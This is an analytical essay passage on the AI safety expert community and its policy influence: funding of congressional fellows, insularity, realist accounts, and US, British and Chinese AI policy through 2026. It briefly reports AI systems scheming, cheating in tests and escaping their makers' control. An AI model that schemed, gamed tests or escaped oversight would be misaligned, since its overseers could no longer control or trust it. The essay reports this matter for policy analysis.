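The study then describes four mechanisms that spread these ideas and turn them into research and advice. Online community-building is the one most people encounter first in their careers. A student who worries about AI finds the forums, reads a fairly standard set of books and takes career advice from 80,000 Hours, whose job board lists positions at AI companies and in the British government. In the podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, from Overthink, Ahmed recalls people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her they didn't really identify with the movement and just liked the community. Some members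 may therefore join for the community and adopt the beliefs later.

Forecasting gives the beliefs a form that officials can use. Members estimate when AI will match human abilities, or how likely it is to kill everyone. A percentage is easier to repeat than an argument, but officials may mistake it for a measurement. At one of his forums on AI, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked each person in the room for their "p(doom)", the community's term for the probability of catastrophe.

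Research papers are the third mechanism. Many appear on the community's forums without peer review, and other members quickly build on them. Prize competitions are open to anyone, so they can reach people who have never visited the forums, but the sponsor still chooses the question and the judges.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that this culture combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that outsiders need to understand it before they can evaluate the claims. That seems right, but a community whose beliefs were true would also need recruits, forecasts, papers and some way of attracting outsiders. The study deliberately leaves out neighbouring groups, such as the researchers who work on bias and other harms of existing AI, so it cannot be used to judge whether AI safety is unusual.

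The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, wanted critical papers that had struggled to get published. Burrell told Hendrix that the contributors helped review one another's work. People with an unpopular view often begin by publishing among friends, and AI safety researchers were in much the same position until a few years ago.

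### Who paid for the advisers in Washington

Many later versions of the critics' charge rely on Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in Congress or the federal government, both of which are short of staff with technical training.

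The fellows worked for senators who were shaping AI legislation. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Schumer relied on for his AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy told applicants on its website that they would be "drafting legislation" and "educating members and colleagues on technology issues".

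Think tanks and nonprofits received larger sums.

| Recipient | Grant from Open Philanthropy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Before its launch in 2019 |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Horizon's first group of fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement | $5.2 million | Late 2022 |
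| RAND, for work on risks from advanced AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for work on biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |

These grants total about $115 million, excluding the Center for AI Safety. Other accounts give figures that are harder to trace. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* puts RAND's share at $25 million, and Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits in the movement spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships alone.

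RAND, which had employed several of the arms controllers in Adler's case, is the critics' best example. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been the founding director of CSET and then a White House official. In an April 2023 email, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND told Politico that he made this request because the draft was unfinished, and that no funder can influence RAND's findings. A second Politico feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that RAND later played a crucial role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI.

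People also moved from these institutes into government by other routes. Ben Buchanan went from CSET to a White House post under the same 1970 law. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that Georgetown kept paying him and the federal government reimbursed it every month. In his case the public bore the cost, although Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding.

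Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said there that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Zwetsloot argued more convincingly that government offices need their own experts so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them, and that he would like permanent staff to make his fellowships unnecessary. Other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows.

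Fortune's description of the influence as covert (Lazzaro, 2023) is too strong for the fellowships, since Politico found many of the fellows' names on Horizon's own website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. He thought Horizon's role suggested an attempt to mask the source of the fellows' money, and he asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent. Legislators ought to know who pays their advisers whether or not AI is dangerous. Ahmed adds that she and her colleagues have seen forum posts where people advised one another to omit a project's connection to effective altruism.

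The criticism now comes from the right as well. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* raises similar questions about Horizon and links them to export controls on advanced chips, which effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to support. The funder, Coefficient Giving, is open about wanting to build a field. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one of its employees describes the job as increasing the number of talented people who aim to prevent global catastrophes, and lists training programmes, university groups and 80,000 Hours among the projects it has supported. Ahmed said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that philanthropies also pay to place journalism fellows in major newsrooms.

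In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed more than a hundred times as much to AI safety as it had set aside for Horizon's first fellows. Most of the money now goes to research, so the financial dependence that critics noticed among policy staff in 2023 may matter more today among the researchers who produce the evidence.

### Experts with interests and patrons

Political scientists made a general form of this objection well before anyone applied it to AI. Toke, Krebs and Sebenius, three critics of Haas's theory, object that experts have their own interests and bargain for them like anyone else. James Sebenius argued in Haas's special issue that an epistemic community, seen as a party to a negotiation, is a coalition of believers. He said its members mainly want governments to adopt their project and try to achieve this by building a coalition large enough to win.

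His version is useful because it does not depend on greed. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that the group, its funders or its grantees were after money, and Dustin Moskovitz promised to put any gains from his investment in Anthropic back into philanthropy. Both statements could be entirely true and Sebenius's point would still hold. A person who expects no profit can still choose which witnesses to recommend and which awkward findings to leave out. Alstott's licensing plan, which he took to staff of both parties before it was public, looks like ordinary coalition-building. (Whether the funders' links to AI companies bend the rules in those companies' favour is a separate charge.)

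The objection applies equally to the people who make it, and if bargaining disqualified experts, officials would have nobody left to ask. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist and one of the main critics of the network in Politico's reporting, had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In September 2023, civil society groups that shared his concerns held their own briefing on Capitol Hill. These groups had much less money, but they were also a coalition with policy goals.

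Earlier expert communities also had patrons. The Air Force funded RAND, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted and paid for the first Pugwash conference, and government agencies funded much of the ozone research. Nobody now treats that funding as a reason to doubt that CFCs destroy ozone, and in general, who funded a claim does not show that it is false.

That reply is correct, but it helps a minister less than it helps a scientist. The funding of ozone research stopped mattering once other people could measure the ozone. A minister who can't check a warning can reasonably ask how many of the people giving it reached their view independently. Their funding is some evidence about that, especially when so much of it comes from one donor.

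The money did not create the worry, though. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already warning in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. The organiser of the extinction statement received a grant from Open Philanthropy, but most of the signatories probably did not depend on the funder. Ahmed herself told Overthink that most of the people she has interviewed are very earnest, and that some don't consider themselves effective altruists or longtermists.

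### Insularity

Dependence on a few donors would matter less if outsiders regularly checked the work, but Transformer, a publication about AI, gives reasons to think they often don't. Researchers, funders and company staff live in the same few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and many are friends, housemates or couples. The evaluator METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, now heads safety at the US government's testing institute, and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled such conflicts in good faith, though outsiders have no easy way to tell.

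Much of the research bypasses academic journals. Some of it appears first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members even if they work in the field. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write academic papers, or were too busy.

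This harms the research itself. Language-processing specialists complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, keep rediscovering old methods. Another group of researchers has compared studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to the work of scientists who thought some fifty years ago that they had taught apes language. The critics consider scheming a serious risk, but they worry that people who already expect it will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, and that a small, overlapping set of authors has written most of the papers.

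Researchers have fair reasons for working outside the usual academic channels. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the models have changed. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and one leading conference has had to condemn reviewers for handing the job to ChatGPT. For years most academics dismissed AI safety as fringe, so the field had little choice but to build its own institutions.

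The movement's members also disagree more than outsiders tend to assume. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that they were "so homogenous in their ideology". But McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. Seventeen people are too few to show how common such dissent is. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, so in this case at least, its money paid for sharp criticism of the field it supports.

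Peer review might not fix the problem. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk and, after removing duplicates and irrelevant articles, examined 81 peer-reviewed papers. They found bold claims with little support, and many definitions of dangerous AI that depended on consciousness or self-awareness. These findings count against the papers more than against the network, because the sample excludes the forum posts and preprints where much of the field's thinking takes place. No step in the chain of beliefs that 80,000 Hours sets out requires a conscious machine.

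The critics also disagree about who belongs to the movement. Bareis and colleagues credit the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk into American policymaking. Yet *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses Andreessen's manifesto as its example of the opposite camp, the accelerationists who want AI built quickly and without regulation. Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement, argues that both camps come from the same bundle of utopian ideologies, which also inspired the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This is plausible as intellectual history, but it is too broad to explain policy because it puts people who want strict limits on AI and people who want none into a single movement.

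*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a more practical remedy. Researchers would have to document their methods, share their materials publicly and disclose the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A tight community could still form, but outsiders could challenge its claims. This would move the field towards the kind of test Ernst Haas had in mind, one that outsiders also accept.

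### Whether future harms crowd out present ones

Many critics' main objection to the network's success is that politicians neglect harms that AI is already causing. Raji includes bias, misinformation, and threats to copyright and privacy among these harms. Senator Cory Booker pointed out that AI already sorts job applications. At the British summit on AI safety in 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs.

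Venkatasubramanian gave the clearest reason to expect a conflict when he said that Congress focuses on a technology once, briefly, and then moves on, so whoever defines the problem in that period has probably defined it for years. Ahmed argues that legislators are losing time they could spend on problems with testable proposed solutions. Representative Ted Lieu noticed in his office that many people warned him about existential threats and very few asked him to regulate facial recognition.

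This dispute is partly a disagreement about evidence. Researchers funded by Open Philanthropy produced a study suggesting that language models could help people make bioweapons. The study angered Raji because she thought anyone could find the same information with Google. Alexander Berger replied in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that data on catastrophes that have not happened are bound to be limited, and that critics had called his organisation's pandemic work speculative before COVID. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because there had been many pandemics before 2020 and there has never been an AI takeover. However, Raji was talking about the models of 2023. Loss of control has become harder to dismiss as science fiction since the hack of Hugging Face, though a catastrophe remains hypothetical.

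It is less clear that one set of concerns has displaced the other in law. Biden's executive order, the document RAND influenced most, covered civil rights and job disruption as well as biosecurity, as Wang notes. Congress had not passed a broad law against algorithmic bias before Horizon's fellows arrived, so they can hardly be the main reason it did not pass one afterwards. RAND's spokesman told Politico that analysts can and should discuss both kinds of risk, which is true but doesn't really answer Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress.

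There is more direct testimony that money has changed what researchers study. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher who had worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said that her superiors pressed staff to concentrate on catastrophic biological risks to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats long predated its first grant in 2016, and that Open Philanthropy had not funded it to study existential risks. Several other researchers would criticise the funder only anonymously, for fear of losing money. These are a few accounts, some from people with a grievance, but applicants can learn what a donor likes to fund even if it gives no orders.

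Oldenburg and Papyshev think each camp narrows the choices governments consider. Those who fear extinction favour central control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critics of present harms consider the system too unjust to reform. The argument is based on one text from each camp, so it may not hold for whole movements.

The network's advantage in money and staff did not last long. Late in 2023 the economist Robin Hanson said that technologists who disagreed with it lacked the funding and organisations to make their case. By the following year, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were part of a lobbying effort on the other side, according to Politico reporting quoted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. In May 2024, *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier 2024) observed that a group of senators had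 published a plan for AI that made headlines mostly for its emphasis on innovation, though it included a section on risks. Lieu, who had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, now said that being scared was not enough to justify a law and that he would need to know what harm it was meant to stop.

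## The view that governments use experts only when it suits them

Scholars in the realist school of international relations hold that governments care most about power and security, because no world authority will protect them from one another. They think expertise matters much less, since a government that wants something can usually find experts who recommend it, and one that has decided against something can ignore or replace its experts. Realists therefore doubt that AI experts have had much influence, however sincere the experts are and whoever pays them. The teaching view and the critics who see a funded movement both assume that the experts have had a good deal.

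Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Suppose a president restricts a powerful hacking tool to keep it away from China, and quotes a laboratory's test results in the speech announcing the restriction. The laboratory may have persuaded him, or he may have wanted the restriction anyway and sent an aide to look for a reason. The speech would be the same either way. We learn more from cases where experts recommended something their government did not already want, or where a government changed its mind while its rivals and supporters stayed the same.

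Haas took the realist case seriously. He reported that studies of American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived, and that governments were no more willing to give up control over technical matters than over security. He added that when experts split into factions, politicians have tended to decide on political grounds. Of the studies in his special issue, the one on money supports the realists most.

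### Keynes, White and the postwar settlement

During the Second World War, British and American officials disagreed about the postwar world economy. The US State Department wanted free trade, while the British war cabinet wanted full employment and was considering keeping imperial preference, which favoured trade within the empire. Trade talks reached a deadlock. Ikenberry (1992) describes in *A World Economy Restored* how treasury officials from both countries then moved the negotiations to exchange rates and international credit, where their economists had much more in common.

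The leading economists were John Maynard Keynes in London and Harry Dexter White in Washington. Both wanted stable currencies that people could freely exchange, a fund to help countries through short-term difficulties, and rules that left governments free to fight unemployment. They differed over who should pay. Keynes proposed an international clearing union that could create $25 billion to $30 billion of a new currency. Countries with trade surpluses would have had to accept it as payment, and the union could have taxed their excess reserves. White's plan was smaller and limited each creditor's obligation to the amount it had paid in.

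The United States was going to be the main creditor, and it got most of what it wanted. In September 1943 the British dropped the idea of unlimited liability for creditors. The 1944 Bretton Woods agreement contained no new currency and left countries in deficit with the main duty to adjust. Britain did win more freedom to change its exchange rate. Ikenberry attributes the two sides' disagreements mainly to their countries' circumstances and much less to professional judgement. A realist would expect roughly this of two economists who shared most of their theory but worked for governments with different interests.

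Ikenberry thinks American dominance explains why the world economy was open, but the State Department's version of free trade would also have been open. Dominance therefore does not explain why the system protected full employment and the welfare state. He credits the economists with those protections, but partly agrees with the realists about why officials listened, which he thinks was mainly because the economists' ideas met a political need. Planners saw the agreement as Keynesian management of the world economy, free traders saw it as a commitment to more trade, and politicians could build a coalition out of both.

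The economists were not a community before governments needed one. Henry Morgenthau, the US treasury secretary, and others brought them into office, and they came to share a purpose as they planned and negotiated. Ikenberry calls them "at best, a primitive epistemic community". Haas treated the study as a limiting case, in which experts agreed only away from the political fight. He concluded from it that, in general, expert networks influence the form of particular policies, but the distribution of power still determines how far states follow the experts' preferences.

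Ikenberry himself gives the experts a little more credit than that. They helped move the talks from a subject on which agreement was impossible to one on which it was possible. AI experts can do something similar by asking a government to test models for hacking ability, which its security agencies already care about, and leaving a ban on more powerful models until later.

He also says his argument would fail if political leaders had already decided what they wanted and hired experts who agreed, or if they would have reached much the same settlement without the experts. Both possibilities are worth checking in AI policy too.

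### Kalish on the United States and China

Daniel Kalish (2025) applies the realist argument to AI in *Existential Risk*, a thesis in government. Kalish asks why AI safety researchers, scientists and advocates have failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China, and compares case studies of the two countries from 2015 to 2024.

Kalish finds that this community had many of the features of an epistemic community, so he does not attribute its failure to a lack of expertise or shared beliefs. The Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate weakened that openness, and the US government went back to treating AI as something to deploy for strategic advantage. The Chinese state supported AI ethics principles and gave experts roles in its institutions, but its policy put ideological conformity and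 national security first. Kalish concludes that great power competition held the experts back in both countries, and that even a strong community can be "structurally sidelined" when its aims conflict with a state's idea of its own power.

The conclusion fits the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan on nuclear weapons, but the study's design is too narrow to establish it for AI. Both countries are in the same competition and both cases end in failure, so we cannot tell what the experts would have achieved without the competition. Some of the causes Kalish identifies in the American case, such as pressure to deregulate, could have done the same damage even if China had no AI industry. It was also early, in 2024, to call any influence short-lived, since the arms controllers needed more than a decade to get their treaty.

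If governments sideline experts because they are competing to lead in AI, experts should have more influence where the government has little chance of leading, as in Britain. The British record fits this prediction, although Britain differs from the two great powers in many other ways.

### Expert advice in China

Chinese experts mostly advise the leadership by invitation. The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body after its Standing Committee, asks scholars to lecture at its study sessions, and it held sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025. Ministries also appoint expert committees. The science ministry set one up in 2019 under Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and the committee published AI governance principles that year. Scientists can reach very senior officials through these channels, perhaps more directly than most of their American colleagues. But the party chooses who speaks, and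 if it rejects an expert's argument, the expert has no opposition party to turn to.

Recognition abroad has also helped experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces China's AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s. In 2023 leading Chinese figures attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed the extinction statement. Their participation made AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, though economic growth still came first. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes, some well-connected Chinese experts built the association as a body that could take part in international discussions.

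This seems to fit the pattern Adler describes, since the idea moved from one country's experts to another's and then into an institution. The realist account also seems accurate, because the Chinese government gained a place in the discussions while giving up very little.

The party has since published stronger warnings. In November 2026 its theory journal, Qiushi, ran an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. That same month, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the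 whole life cycle of AI systems.

The essay shows that the causal beliefs of the AI risk network are now acceptable at a high level of the party. This counts somewhat against Kalish, whose Chinese case ends two years earlier. But the essay does not show who persuaded whom, and a party so concerned with control has its own reasons to worry about machines it cannot control. An essay about global governance may also be partly diplomacy, because a country that is behind gives up less by accepting international limits.

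The legislation will be better evidence about this view once its text exists. Realists would find it hard to explain a law that made Chinese companies hold back a competitive model until it passed a test for loss of control. Standards that mostly restrict what chatbots say about politics would fit Kalish's account very well.

### The American change of course

The United States is the most informative case because it has changed course twice since 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some information-sharing with the federal government, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. The next month, at the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each created an AI safety institute. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test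 their models.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Later that year his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science policy, reported that the center's priorities had also changed and that it would now be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research.

Then, in the spring of 2026, the administration turned back towards oversight. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos that could find and exploit security flaws in software, and officials worried about the implications for national security. Fortune (2026) called the change a "head-spinning policy pirouette". In early May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new administration's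 priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Trump was then due to sign an executive order on May 21, but he called off the signing. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). He signed a weaker version on June 2 without a ceremony. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14. Companies take part voluntarily, and The Washington Times (2026) notes that the order forbids anyone to interpret it as a licensing requirement.

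A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told NOTUS that the administration's new tone was "an immense shift". Competition with China cannot explain this shift by itself, because it was just as intense in 2025, when the administration rejected AI safety. The difference was that officials now knew more about what a model could do. The realist view is therefore poor at explaining why the administration acted, but much better at explaining why it then asked so little of the companies, and why it asked for less when they complained. Haas drew a similar lesson from Bretton Woods.

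The administration also took harsher action, imposing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to block the Anthropic models to a struggle among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser, David Sacks, his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and several business leaders. The centre apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline, and its director received a briefing on what the model could do, but neither seems to have had much effect on the decision.

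That is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that governments use experts only when it suits them. The government's own specialists had done the tests and were available, yet the decision went ahead more or less without them. But the struggle that Transformer describes looks more like ordinary politics than like realism in the sense of great power competition, where a state calculates its interest against a rival. Some of the people involved wanted the models blocked, others wanted access restored, and others pressed for terms that suited industry.

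In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Days later, Trump put a four-member Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy (Gulf News, 2026, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*).

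### The British and American institutes in 2026

The two institutes began in the same month with similar names and similar jobs. They are now very different.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name at founding, November 2023 | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (2026) |
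| Money for 2026 | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | About $15 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the British total |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Leadership | A former GCHQ official as interim director | No permanent director; the head of NIST is acting director |

The British budget in the table is inferred from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the British figure. Transformer puts it at $15 million by adding half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger centre, also uses the $15 million figure.

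Neither the British institute nor the American centre can order a company to do anything, so legal power does not explain why the British one seems to have more influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and other agencies, and its advice informs regulation. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable also list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered, but none that the American centre did. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, has some reason to want safety institutes to look useful, but anyone can check those documents.

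A realist could explain the British case without giving the experts much credit. Britain has no companies to rival the largest American AI companies, so it loses little by examining their models, and it gains a say in a technology it doesn't control. The institute's change of name also fits this explanation. The explanation may be right, but the government still needed somebody to tell it that testing was possible and worth paying for.

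The American centre's official duties lean much further towards the state's interests. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not on the list, although the centre's research blog has discussed AI agents that cheat in tests. The centre must also assess rivals' systems, look for back doors in them, and protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. (The phrase "super intelligence" comes from a September 2026 order which, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported, made it the federal government's preferred term for AI.)

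The administration has also intervened directly. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, reported that officials had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

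The administration's treatment of its security agencies is also hard for realism to explain. The June order gave important tasks to the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. By then, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the administration had cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. A government that always knew its security interests would be unlikely to have made these cuts shortly before it needed the agency to deal with models like Mythos.

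### Whether survival counts as influence

Haas could reply to much of this that the American institute survived, as his account of institutionalisation predicts. Trump revoked Biden's order and rejected much of the thinking behind it, but he kept the institute. When Mythos alarmed his officials in 2026, they already had an office that tested models, with staff who knew how to do it and agreements with two of the leading companies made under Biden. Paul Christiano, who joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety.

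The centre had also acquired defenders from outside the safety movement. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked two White House officials to let the centre resume publishing its reports, in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced a bill in June, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, to establish the centre in law. The bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House rules allowed at that stage, while a broader draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million.

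Institutionalisation has faced an easier test in Britain. The institute began under a Conservative government and continued after Labour won the July 2024 election, but Labour was never hostile to it.

A realist can answer that the American centre survived because the administration found new uses for it, and that an office can lose its purpose while keeping its staff. This objection seems fair, and we can judge it by asking whether the centre still does anything the administration would prefer it not to do. Publishing test results was the clearest example, and the administration stopped it. The centre's website still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, but a government competing with China has little reason to hide that assessment.

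So the centre has kept its ability to test models but lost much of its influence. That ability is still useful, since recruiting people who can test advanced models takes years, and a government usually discovers it needs them in the middle of a crisis. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that there may be little change until "some scary thing happens", and then a sudden interest in strengthening the centre. Haas and Ikenberry both thought experts have their best chance of influence at such moments.

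The centre is less certain to last until then. None of its current responsibilities is written into law, so until Congress passes a bill like Obernolte's, the administration can take most of them away whenever it likes.

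## Whether AI experts agree enough to be heard as one voice

Agreement among experts matters a great deal in Haas's theory, since officials who cannot check a warning can still count the experts who repeat it. Members of an epistemic community persuade officials by giving the same account of cause and effect, but they do not have to agree on everything. The arms controllers of the 1960s disagreed about missile defence and still influenced two governments, because most of them shared a theory of what makes nuclear war likely.

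The three views of the AI risk network differ on what agreement among experts would prove. On the teaching view, agreement makes experts persuasive. Critics who see a funded movement expect the network's members to agree because the same forums and programmes recruited them, so these critics give more weight to experts outside it. Realists think a government will choose among experts who disagree and ignore experts who agree on something inconvenient. The most useful evidence therefore covers AI experts in general and shows how specific their agreement is.

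### What the 2023 statement committed people to

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, hundreds of prominent people signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. The statement did not request a particular policy, as the letter had, or explain what governments should do. It also gave no probability or date for extinction and did not explain how it would happen.

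People could therefore sign the statement even if they disagreed about nearly everything else. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it and kept building more capable models, which many supporters of the March letter would consider reckless. The statement is good evidence that its signatories share a value, but weak evidence that they share causal beliefs.

### The Delphi study and its definition of catastrophe

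For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts in 37 countries to assess 24 risks, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030.

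On average, the panel's experts gave a probability of more than 10 per cent to a catastrophic outcome for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. The averages were highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21 per cent). The average was about 17 per cent for AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, the risk closest to loss of control. The averages fell when the experts assumed pragmatic, cost-effective safeguards, but five risks stayed above 10 per cent and none fell below 5 per cent.

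In these numbers, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm to something like privacy or democracy. A minister who saw the numbers without this definition would probably take them as a forecast of mass death. But a cyberattack that did more than $100 billion of damage would count even if nobody died. Hurricane Katrina did that much damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people.

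The scale in effect equates one death with $100,000. American regulators use a figure of more than $10 million per death when they compare the cost of a safety rule with the lives it would save. At that rate, a million deaths would correspond to at least $10 trillion. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, partly because some of the risks already caused more than that much damage each year. They acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level may not be equivalent.

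The definition helps explain some odd results. The experts gave false or misleading information a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and environmental harm from AI a 12 per cent chance even with safeguards. Few experts can have meant that either would kill a million people by 2030. The survey asked for one probability covering both deaths and financial losses, so the two can't be separated. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for far deadlier events by 2030, such as the deaths of 800 million people.

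The averages also don't show how much the experts disagreed. On who is vulnerable and who is responsible, Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus only if at least 90 per cent of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts reached consensus on many of these questions, including most of those where they gave the developers of general-purpose AI the main responsibility. Saeri and colleagues did not apply this test to severity, and they report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. The experts disagreed more about misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. Each expert chose three top concerns, and only 27 per cent included the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

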